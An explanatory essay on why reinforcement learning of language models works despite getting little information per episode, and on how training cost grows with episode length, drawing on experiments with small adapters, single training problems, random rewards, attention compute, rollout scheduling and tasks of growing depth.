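*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, responds to the argument as made by Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Its author had found the argument convincing but was puzzled that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within as few as ten steps, which would be practically impossible in pretraining. The post proposes that this happens because the reward measures exactly what the trainer wants, while next-token prediction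 measures it only incidentally, so most of what pretraining teaches is noise for the task. As evidence, it cites supervised training on a model's own successful attempts, which gives feedback on every token and should work much better if bits per token were what mattered, yet works less well than reinforcement learning. The post gives no measurements of its own for this comparison.

The same post accepts that the shortage of bits is real. Reinforcement learning can move a model only a short way from its pretrained state. This would explain why Atari agents that learned from scratch needed millions of hours of play, and why developers now add a stage of "mid-training" on text that resembles agent work, so that the model succeeds some of the time before reinforcement learning begins.

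### How little information a run can get by on

If reinforcement learning passes on so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. One run trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the model could receive at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest adapter, which has about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the full model, as the argument predicts. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the version of R1 that skipped supervised fine-tuning, received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million episodes.

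In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 76 to 91 percent, while supervised fine-tuning with the same number of trained parameters raised it only to 83 percent. On a harder group of six benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave 87 percent of the improvement from training the whole model.

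A 26-byte update is 208 bits, and a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so a few hundred results could in principle have been enough to identify the right update. The run used about 90,000 episodes (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes through the set), so the limit on information did not hold training back. Some of the improvement may also have been easy to get, since the same model scored 88 percent on GSM8K before training when the second set of experiments used a different prompt format.

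### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, repeatedly on a single problem. The problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do every step except the last, taking the cube root of 2,048, which it sometimes got wrong. Training raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0 to 72.8 percent, compared with 73.6 percent after training on 1,209 problems.

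Training on one problem reduces the number of distinct problems needed, but not the number of episodes. Each step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, and the model began to overfit only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million episodes. Wang and colleagues say the method doesn't save computation and may need more.

Much of the improvement also came from learning to format answers rather than from better mathematics. The untrained model put its final answer in the required box only 60 percent of the time and often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Training on the same problem with a reward only for format still raised accuracy to 65.4 percent, against 72.8 percent with a reward for correct answers, so format accounts for about four fifths of the gain. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, training on one problem raised accuracy by only 5 points, though training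 on the full set of 1,209 did no better.

Training on a single problem can also improve performance in other subjects. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on single problems, with 2,048 attempts per step for 140 steps, or about 287,000 episodes. Training on one prealgebra problem raised the model's average score across subjects from 6.4 to 29.2, while training on a selected set of 1,389 problems raised it to 25.0. Both runs scored 38.0 on mathematics, so the single problem's advantage came from other subjects, such as physics and computer science. This counts somewhat against Ord's idea that reinforcement learning produces only narrow gains. But putting a worked prealgebra example in the model's prompt before this training raised the average to 19.4, which suggests that the model already had much of this broader ability.

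Very small training sets sometimes lead to worse results. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), training sets of various sizes led to similar accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, except for a set of eight problems, which led to lower accuracy.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Even rewards assigned at random, which carry no bits of information about which answers are correct, can improve some models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

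One explanation is that the Qwen model had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the remaining text 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that much of the apparent gain only returned the model to the score it got without its chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message. These findings also weaken the single-problem results, because most of them rely on Qwen models and the same benchmark.

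Contamination can't be the full explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained saved versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones, and versions from mid-training could improve with either. In one experiment, they gave two versions the same saved answers and random rewards. The version from the end of pretraining gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on which model had written the answers, and the version from early mid-training gained 4.5 or 13.7. The best run went from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the averages are a better guide because picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing the correct answers.

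In another of their comparisons, which bears more directly on training cost, two versions started at the same 3.5 percent accuracy, but one reached 8.5 percent and the other 55 percent in their best runs with correct rewards. At the start, a pass or fail carried about 0.22 bits of information for both. They differed in how much they had already learned in pretraining, which their initial accuracy didn't reveal.

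### When episodes lengthen during training

It is tempting to blame scarce information for weak returns to extra reinforcement-learning compute, but a constant handicap doesn't have that effect. Suppose performance rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute C. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute for the same information, performance becomes

a + b log₁₀(C / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b log₁₀ C

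The curve starts later, but each further tenfold increase still adds b points.

The slope does change if episodes get longer as training goes on. Suppose each step has the same number of episodes and their length grows in proportion to the number of steps taken so far. Step 1,000 then costs ten times as much as step 100, and the total cost of N steps is proportional to

1 + 2 + … + N ≈ N²/2

When episode length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the number of steps grows only as the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute allows 10 times the steps. If performance rises by b points with each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by b/2 points with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with b at constant length. More generally, if length grows as the k-th power of the number of steps, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is b/(k + 1).

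R1-Zero's answers grew roughly steadily, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the growth was steady, the average answer was 4,750 tokens, and the run generated about nine and a half times as much text as it would have at a constant 500. Lengthening episodes in this way halves the slope, which is a smaller effect than the roughly threefold disadvantage Ord has estimated for reinforcement learning relative to pretraining, so it can explain only part of that disadvantage. The longer answers were also part of how the model got better, so a developer who caps the length to save compute may give up some of that improvement.

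### From bits to cost

If a model needs B bits from the grader to reach some level of skill, it needs at least B / H(p) episodes. This number doesn't depend on episode length, so if B and the success rate stay the same, making episodes ten times as long raises the minimum training cost tenfold, as in Cotra's formula. If the success rate also falls from 50 to 1 percent, the minimum cost rises 124-fold. If pretraining or practice on short tasks has already taught the model most of what the long task requires, B is smaller and the minimum cost may hardly rise.

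Nobody knows B in advance for a real task, and the one case above where a rough estimate is possible, the 13-parameter run, used hundreds of times more episodes than the minimum. The actual number of episodes could therefore rise or fall a lot as tasks get longer without reaching the minimum. The experiments on small updates and single problems don't show whether it rises or falls, because they capped answers at about 3,000 to 8,000 tokens and didn't compare different lengths. The count of bits also leaves out credit assignment. A failure carries the same information whether the mistake is somewhere in a hundred tokens or a million, but finding it by averaging over many episodes is likely to take more episodes when there are a million tokens.

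## What a longer episode costs in compute and time

The compute an episode takes is roughly proportional to its length for short episodes but not for long ones, especially if compute is measured in chip time rather than arithmetic operations. The comparisons so far assumed that an episode ten times as long takes ten times as much compute.

### Arithmetic per token

A model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to process a token, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP to generate one. Training on that token takes about 6N more, with 2N to run the text through the model again and 4N for the backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and weights. The total is about 8N per token. Setups that also recompute each token's probability under older weights or a reference model use another 2N for each pass.

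During training, text that an agent reads takes about as much compute to process as text it writes. The loss excludes text the agent reads, such as file contents and error messages, but the forward and backward passes still run over this text because the agent's later actions depend on it.

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. *Kimi K3* (2026), an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is close to this size, with 104 billion active parameters.

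| Episode length | FLOP per episode | Episodes for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.25 billion |
| 100,000 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 125 million |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 12.5 million |

At DeepSeek-R1's batch size of 512 episodes, 12.5 million episodes would be enough for about 24,000 training steps.

### Attention

The 8N rule leaves out attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens. For each new token, every attention layer compares that token with all the earlier ones and then takes a weighted average of what it has stored about them. With L layers of width d and t earlier tokens, this takes about 4Ldt FLOP. Over an episode of T tokens the average t is T/2, so generating a token costs 2LdT on average and training on it costs three times as much. Dividing the total by 8N gives

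attention cost / parameter cost = L × d × T / N

A conventional model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240 has about 100 billion parameters. Its attention takes as much compute as everything else when a sequence is about 122,000 tokens long.

| Episode length | Attention relative to the rest | Total FLOP | Episodes for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.08 | 8.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 billion |
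| 100,000 tokens | 0.82 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 69 million |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 8.2 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 million |

At a million tokens, the 24,000 training steps shrink to about 2,700.

Attention takes up a large share of compute at shorter lengths in small models than in large ones. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) found in *The Markovian Thinker* that the non-attention parts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model dominate compute only below about 32,000 tokens. The formula gives about 35,000 tokens for that model, which has 28 layers and a width of 1,536.

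Attention also becomes a large part of the compute at shorter lengths in mixture-of-experts models, where each token uses only some of the weights but still attends to all earlier tokens. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) compares models with 64 and 128 attention heads, the parallel units that divide the work of each attention layer. At a length of 128,000 tokens, using 128 heads would have raised the FLOP for generation by 83 percent. Doubling the heads roughly doubles the attention work and nothing else, so attention must already have been about 83 percent of the total with 64 heads. If that figure is for a token preceded by the full 128,000, attention over a whole episode takes as much compute as everything else combined once the episode reaches roughly 50,000 tokens. Doubling the heads improved validation loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent, and the team kept 64.

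Sparse attention reduces the number of earlier entries that each token attends to. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that merge neighbouring tokens into compressed entries, score these with an index that takes little compute, and attend only to the best matches. Other layers compress the text much more and attend to all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27 percent as many FLOP per token as V3.2, even though V3.2 already had a form of sparse attention and fewer active parameters.

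Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size state, which the model updates as it goes. Each token then takes the same amount of compute wherever it comes in the episode. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers. If the 100-billion-parameter model above did the same, and the linear attention added negligible compute, a million-token episode would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a third of the figure for full attention. Attention compute in the remaining quarter of the layers would still grow with the square of the episode length, but it would not exceed the compute for the rest of the model until about 490,000 tokens.

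Developers can also keep the context short. With compaction, ten windows of 100,000 tokens take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a fifth of what a single million-token window needs, if the summaries are brief. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with a simpler version that has it reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens and carry over little more than the question and the last 4,000 tokens. The model did at least as well on mathematics as one trained the ordinary way with the same 24,000-token limit. They estimate that at an average of 96,000 tokens, their method would take 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 for ordinary training. The method has trouble with tasks that need a long memory, such as crosswords, where words the model has already found drop out of its context.

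### Why generation takes most of the time

Ignoring attention, generation uses a quarter of the FLOP (2N out of 8N), but it usually takes most of the time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of about 70 percent of each training step, 85 percent, and over 90 percent for long outputs. The survey's own runs gave 49 percent, rising to 58 percent with longer chains of thought. *RollVerify* (2026) puts the usual share at 70 to 80 percent. *PEARL* (2026) measured 81.8 percent in an agent run on software repairs, even though generation had four times as many chips as training.

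If generation takes 70 percent of the time and runs on the same chips as training, those chips do arithmetic about a seventh as fast during generation as during training. Two runs with equal FLOP can therefore cost very different amounts, so GPU-hours are a better measure of what a developer pays.

Training can process all the tokens of a finished episode in parallel, but generation has to produce them one at a time. For each new token, a chip reads from memory the model's active weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so chips serve many episodes at once and use each reading of the weights for all of them. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scheduling, found that each request ran about half as fast in a batch of 256 as it did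 alone. The full batch therefore produced about 128 times as many tokens per second as a single request running alone.

Episodes share the model's weights, but each has its own cache, which grows with every token. The longer the episodes, the fewer fit in memory at once. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of tokens a chip generates per second is inversely proportional to episode length. An episode ten times as long would then take a hundred times as much chip time, because it has ten times as many tokens and the chip generates them at a tenth of the rate.

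*TAILROLL* includes a rough test in which Qwen3-14B trained on competition mathematics under two length limits, without the paper's own scheduling method. Multiplying speed by time gives the number of tokens per step.

| | 8,000-token limit | 16,000-token limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 4,423 | 2,365 | 0.53 |
| Tokens per step | 2.9 million | 4.6 million | 1.6 |
| Generation time per step | 645 s | 1,946 s | 3.0 |
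| Time for the whole step | 976 s | 3,135 s | 3.2 |

The model wrote 1.6 times as much text but took three times as long. Based on a FLOP count that includes attention, the expected increase would be about 1.7 times. The rest of the step slowed even more, from 331 to 1,189 seconds, so generation's share of the time fell from 66 to 62 percent. This is only one pair of runs, but it is consistent with the argument that time grows much faster than length.

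Longer episodes also require more memory for training. When Feng and Bertoncini adapted their system to Kimi K3, the standard code for one type of operation would have stored over 100 gigabytes of intermediate results per chip at about 100,000 tokens. They rewrote it to store about a sixth as much and recompute the rest when needed.

### Waiting for the slowest episode

In synchronous training, the weight update can't start until every episode in the batch has finished. In one *TAILROLL* workload, the median request took 5 seconds, but one in a hundred took 86 seconds or more. Across the tests, the engines (groups of chips that each run a copy of the model) were idle for 17 to 57 percent of the generation phase. *TAILROLL* also tested an idealized dispatcher that was given the length of every answer in advance, but its finishing time was within 0.2 percent of the ordinary dispatcher's, because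 generation can't finish before the longest answer does, and that answer's tokens have to be generated one after another.

If each training step waits for its episodes to finish, episode length sets a minimum duration for the run that extra chips can't reduce. At 50 tokens per second, an episode of 10,000 tokens takes a little over 3 minutes, one of 100,000 takes 33 minutes, and one of a million takes about five and a half hours. A run of 1,000 steps that each wait for a million-token episode would last more than 230 days.

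### Tools and sandboxes

Agent episodes can take extra compute if the model has to reprocess its context between turns. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens to its context. If the chips keep the stored context between turns, the model processes 100,000 tokens. If they discard it while a tool is running, to make room for other episodes, the model has to process the whole context again at each turn, or about 5 million tokens in all. Processing them takes the 100-billion-parameter model 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than 12 times the 8 × 10¹⁶ for generating and training on the whole episode once.

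Reusing stored context avoids most of this, but it takes up memory while the agent waits, and the system must send each new turn to chips that still hold the episode's cache. NVIDIA (2026) promotes its Dynamo software for this and claims that such improvements can let developers complete more training steps on the same budget.

Each agent episode also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, where the agent can run commands. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's system, in which one unit of about 160 machines serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 open at once. Sandboxes spend much of their time waiting for the model's next action, so a single machine can hold up to 3,200 of the lighter kind. But each sandbox's files and processes stay in memory throughout the episode, so longer episodes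 occupy memory for longer.

At Amazon, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Sandman* that sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0 percent as much as the GPUs in three groups of training runs. Sampled sandboxes spent 74 to 91 percent of their lifetimes waiting for the model. In the steps that Yan and colleagues traced, running the tests that determine the reward took 8 to 11 percent of step time with one test suite and 38 percent with two, while waiting for an agent's sandbox to start took at most 0.9 percent.

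Graviet, Pesut and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that starting a sandbox takes about the same time however long the episode lasts, so it matters most for short episodes. In a test on web-browsing tasks, *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) cut preparation from 10.4 to 0.5 seconds by reusing running environments, which reduced the time for a batch of eight episodes from 45 seconds to 7. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a coding agent's own work takes up most of the episode. Setup and checking add little time on average, though they occasionally take very long.

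### Remedies and stale data

Most remedies for slow generation stop the update from waiting for every episode. Asynchronous training runs generation and weight updates at the same time, usually on separate chips. Partial rollout pauses unfinished episodes, trains on the finished ones and resumes the rest later. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues collects reported results, including these:

| Method | What it does | Reported gain | Drawback |
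|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | Trains while generation continues | 2.77 times the throughput | Some episodes come from older weights |
| LlamaRL | The same, with a 405-billion-parameter model | Steps 10.7 times as fast | Data is one update old |
| RollPacker | Groups long answers into separate steps | 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast overall | Relies on predicting length |
| APRIL | Starts extra answers and resumes unfinished ones later | 22.5 percent more throughput on average | Resumed answers mix old and new weights |
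| TLT | A small model drafts tokens for the main model to check | 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast overall | Needs idle chips for the small model |

The gains are measured against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Faster generation also doesn't guarantee that learning takes less compute or time. A system that generates episodes twice as fast saves nothing if it needs twice as many to learn the same amount. Only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey report gains in both speed and the amount learned from the episodes.

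*TAILROLL* moves requests from busy engines to idle ones and stops the slowest answers once at least three others in the group have finished. This shortened whole training steps by 21 percent at the 8,000-token limit and 22 percent at the 16,000-token limit, with no loss of training reward. But the answers it stops are the long ones, so the model gets less practice at long episodes.

A similar bias can arise when a system restarts interrupted episodes from the beginning. Suppose every 1,000 tokens carry a 1 percent chance of interruption. An answer of 1,000 tokens finishes without interruption 99 percent of the time, but one of 100,000 tokens does so only 37 percent of the time. Short answers are then overrepresented in the training data, and the model learns to write them. *DeepSeek-V4* avoids this by saving each token as the model generates it and resuming from the same point. The sandbox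 system also logs commands and their results so that a resumed agent doesn't repeat actions it has already taken.

By the time of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek used asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning. Training interrupts the episodes in progress once enough samples are finished, so a long episode can contain text from several versions of the model. An earlier design started a new task only when a whole group had finished, so it often stalled on the group's slowest member.

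Text generated by older weights is called stale or off-policy data. It reflects what a previous version of the model would do, so it is a less reliable guide to improving the current one. Papers disagree on how much this matters. *DARTS* (2026) considers the staleness from partial rollout negligible but warns that fully asynchronous training can become unstable. *RollVerify* argues that partial rollout also leaves very stale episodes in the data, and that these may lower final accuracy.

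In AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Chengxi Taylor of the startup General Reasoning says that, in the company's experience, data up to eight updates old is normally acceptable. If a million-token episode takes five and a half hours, staying within that limit requires at least 42 minutes between updates. A run of 1,000 updates then takes 29 days, compared with 230 if each update waits for a full episode. The minimum time between updates still rises in proportion to the duration of the longest episodes. Taylor suggests training before an episode ends, using a critic's estimate in place of the final reward. This removes the wait but makes the update depend on the critic's accuracy.

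Asynchronous training still leaves some chips idle. In *TAILROLL*, idle time within the generation phase rose from 17 percent to 22 percent when data could be one update old, and to 27 percent when it could be two updates old. In three groups of asynchronous runs at Amazon, the chips that update the weights spent 65 to 78 percent of each step waiting for data.

### How cost grows with length

For the 100-billion-parameter model, each tenfold increase in length multiplies the FLOP per episode as follows:

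| Design | From 10,000 to 100,000 tokens | From 100,000 to 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 17 times | 50 times |
| Linear attention in three quarters of layers | 12 times | 25 times |
| Full attention, with compaction every 100,000 tokens | 17 times | 10 times |

The FLOP needed for an episode grow nearly in proportion to its length up to a few tens of thousands of tokens. Beyond that, they grow faster with full attention, approaching the square of the length. Sparse attention, linear attention and compaction bring the growth closer to proportional.

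Chip time grows faster than FLOP when the whole episode stays in context, because longer caches also slow down generation. In theory, chip time grows with the square of length even where attention adds little arithmetic, and in the *TAILROLL* runs it rose at least that steeply. The clock time of a single episode grows at least in proportion to its tokens, and tool calls add to it. Fixed start-up overhead makes the growth less steep, but mainly for short episodes.

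In Cotra's formula, the compute for a sample is exactly proportional to its length. With full attention and the same number of episodes, going from 100,000 to a million tokens would raise FLOP with a slope of about 1.7 instead of 1, and GPU-hours probably with a slope closer to 2. Developers can bring the slope back to near 1 by limiting how much context the model keeps, as long as the task doesn't depend on the omitted context.

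## Experiments that lengthen the task and hold the rest fixed

A few research groups have lengthened a task while keeping the model and the rules the same, to test whether the number of episodes the model needs changes. In the experiments with language models, longer tasks mostly needed more episodes or made training fail, so cost rose more steeply than Cotra's formula predicts. The size of the difference varied widely.

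### Handwritten digits with delayed credit

The earliest of these tests was done with Cotra's report in mind and did not involve a language model. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained small image networks from scratch to label handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network saw one random digit at a time and received a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Each label affected only its own reward, but the researchers made the training algorithm also credit it with later rewards, whose weight was multiplied by a factor γ at each step. They defined the horizon h by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). At h = 1 the algorithm counts only the immediate reward. At h = 256 the weight shrinks by less than 1 percent per step, so the credit for each label includes rewards for hundreds of unrelated digits.

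Those extra rewards are pure noise. If the reward at one step has variance v, the later rewards add a variance of

(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × v = (h + 1/h − 2) × v/4

This is zero at h = 1, about 3.5v at h = 16 and about 64v at h = 256. The variance of a weight update therefore has a fixed part, which comes from the task itself, and a part that grows almost in proportion to h. A batch c times as large cancels a c-fold increase in variance, so the number of samples needed should be

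samples ≈ a + b × h

The number of digits the networks needed to reach 99 percent accuracy followed this line closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks.

If the number of samples needed is a + b × horizon, its slope on a log-log graph starts near 0 and approaches 1 as the horizon grows. With a = 100 and b = 1, increasing the horizon from 1 to 10 raises the number of samples from 101 to 110, while increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number from 1,100 to 10,100. Each sample is a single action, so compute grows at most in proportion to the horizon.

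Hilton and colleagues also examined how the horizon affects the power law relating compute to the best model size. In Cotra's formula, the horizon multiplies the compute and does not change the exponent. The results mostly matched this formula, with a longer horizon shifting the whole curve towards more compute. The fitted exponent fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, but the larger networks had not trained long enough at long horizons for the exponent to be measured properly.

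Their fitted equations also give a rough estimate of the shift. The compute budget at which a network of about a million parameters is the best choice rises 2.4-fold between h = 1 and h = 64, and doubles between h = 64 and h = 256. Making the horizon 256 times as long therefore raises this budget only about 4.8-fold, because the part that doesn't depend on the horizon still makes up much of the total.

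The digit experiment isolates the noise caused by poor credit assignment and leaves out the other things that make long tasks hard. The digits are independent, so the network never has to get a long sequence right before it sees any reward. Hilton and colleagues say they did not analyze exploration or curricula, and that it is unclear whether any realistic task has a fixed part small enough to ignore. They also trained agents on the game Dota 2, where a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training as on digits at h = 1. Dota 2's longer horizon is a plausible reason, but the two tasks also differ in nearly every other way.

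### The same decisions, repeated more often

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended the question to language-model agents in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They built tasks that vary only in the number of actions needed for success, with the same decision rules and reasoning. According to the research index labindex, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, with checks on a 4-billion-parameter model. In Sudoku, according to the same index, the number of empty cells set the length. The other tasks were Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle) and shopping on a simulated website.

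Lengthening the task alone destabilized training, and in some cases the agent's performance collapsed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment and to exploration, which is harder because a longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong before it receives any reward. Zhang cites a similar failure in another project, RAGEN, in which agents that received feedback only at the end of an episode settled into repetitive, safe actions.

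Two changes made training stable again. One let the agent use actions that bundle several steps, and the other divided the goal into subgoals. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often complete longer ones without further training, according to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. Kim and colleagues call this horizon generalization. But when the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again during training, the run eventually collapsed, according to labindex. An agent that can complete tasks of a given length may therefore still fail to train stably at that length.

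A run that collapses never reaches its target accuracy, so it adds no point to a cost curve. But such a collapse rules out one simple reading of Cotra's formula, that a developer can always train on a task ten times longer by using ten times the compute and the same training method.

Episodes can also grow beyond what the task requires. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 actions. On the longest puzzles, the agent trained with GRPO took more unnecessary turns as training went on, while the agent trained with the paper's own method stayed close to the minimum. The two methods used different sampling settings during training, which could account for part of the gap.

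### Proofs of increasing depth

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of a slope. It introduces ScaleLogic, a generator of logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about people, then gives four statements, exactly one of which follows from the list. The adjectives are made up so that general knowledge doesn't help. The depth D is the number of inferences between the given facts and the conclusion. To make the wrong statements hard to dismiss, the generator writes an equally deep proof for each and then breaks one link.

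The team trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B for each maximum depth D, on puzzles drawn evenly from depths 1 to D, and counted the training steps it took to reach 90 percent accuracy on new puzzles. Each update used eight attempts at each of 256 puzzles, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of episodes, apart from the groups of attempts the algorithm discards.

With rules of the simplest kind ("if Alice is X, then Alice is Y"), the model needed 12 steps at depth 16, 27 at depth 32, 53 at depth 64 and 80 at depth 96. Doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. When the rules could also contain "and", "or" and "not", it needed 21 steps at depth 6, 66 at depth 10 and 145 at depth 14. In every version a power law fitted the results better than an exponential did. The exponent, which is the slope on a log-log graph, rose with the richness of the logic:

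| Rules allowed | Slope in training steps | Slope in FLOP | Slope in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then only | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 2.26 | 2.40 |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 2.26 | 2.33 |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | 3.12 | 3.09 |

By these fits, a tenfold increase in depth takes about 28 times the FLOP in the simplest logic and about 1,300 times in the richest.

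Wang and colleagues checked whether wording or prompt length could explain the pattern. Inserting "and", "or" and "for any" into the simple rules without changing their logic left the slope near 1. A simple puzzle of depth 96 took 80 steps to learn with a prompt of about 3,000 tokens, while the richest puzzles at depth 8 took 98 steps with prompts of 744 tokens.

Episode length grew much more slowly than depth, though. In the simplest logic, the total text generated and the number of training steps both grew with an exponent of 1.05, so the model wrote about as much per step at every depth. In the richest logic, the exponent was 2.97 for text and 2.60 for steps, so text per step grew only as D^0.37, or 29 percent for each doubling of depth. The steep slopes mostly reflect how much harder deep proofs are to learn, and only slightly how much longer they take to write.

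The training schedule mattered nearly as much as the logic. For rules with "and", the team compared three schedules, with three runs at each depth:

| Puzzles used in training | Slope in steps | Extra steps for ten times the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deepest | 2.36 | 229-fold |
| An even mix of depths | 1.70 | 50-fold |
| A curriculum | 1.33 | 21-fold |

The curriculum made the puzzles deeper whenever training accuracy reached 70 percent. With it, the model began writing long chains of thought at about the same stage of training regardless of the final depth. Under the other schedules, this happened later and less predictably for deeper puzzles. The curriculum helped less in the richest logic, where it lowered the slope from 2.60 to 2.30. The slope also varied by algorithm, at 2.05 for plain GRPO and 1.70 for DAPO with an even mix.

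The trained models could also solve problems somewhat deeper than those they were trained on. In the richest logic, accuracy fell to chance at about three times the maximum training depth.

The team fitted most slopes to a few depths with one run at each, and describes them as a summary of the observed range, not a law that holds at every depth. Lowering the target to 85 percent accuracy made the slopes slightly steeper but did not change their order. The team also ran some of the experiments on Qwen3-8B and a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model.

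### Chains of school mathematics problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, made long problems by joining short ones from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In one example, the first problem asks what Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, which is $10. The second sets the price of a wallet at ten times that answer and asks how much more money Betty needs to buy it, which is $5. The third uses that 5 as the number of pages in each letter James writes to two friends twice a week, and asks how many pages he writes in a year. The model gets a reward only if the last answer, 1,040, is right.

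Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct solved 82.8 percent of single problems before this training. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5 percent of two-problem chains and 56.7 percent of three-problem chains. It actually solved 35.1 and 20.1 percent. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains need skills of their own, such as keeping track of earlier results, which single problems don't teach. They then compared four ways of training, giving each the same compute:

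| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Even mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Only the curriculum helped with the longest chains. It also raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a much harder competition, from 5.1 to 10.5 percent.

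#### Why direct training can take exponentially many episodes

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the answer, then a chain of H steps earns a reward with probability p^H. When rewards are rare, the useful signal in a batch is proportional to the number of successful episodes in it. Keeping the signal constant therefore takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/p^H, which is exponential in H. Suppose that a worthwhile update needs ten successes:

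| Steps in the chain | Reward rate at p = 0.8 | Episodes for ten successes | Reward rate at p = 0.99 | Episodes for ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 31 | 95% | 11 |
| 10 | 11% | 93 | 90% | 11 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 867 | 82% | 12 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 700,000 | 61% | 17 |

In the model that Motwani and colleagues analyze, the expected improvement from each update also shrinks exponentially with H, even when the batch is large enough.

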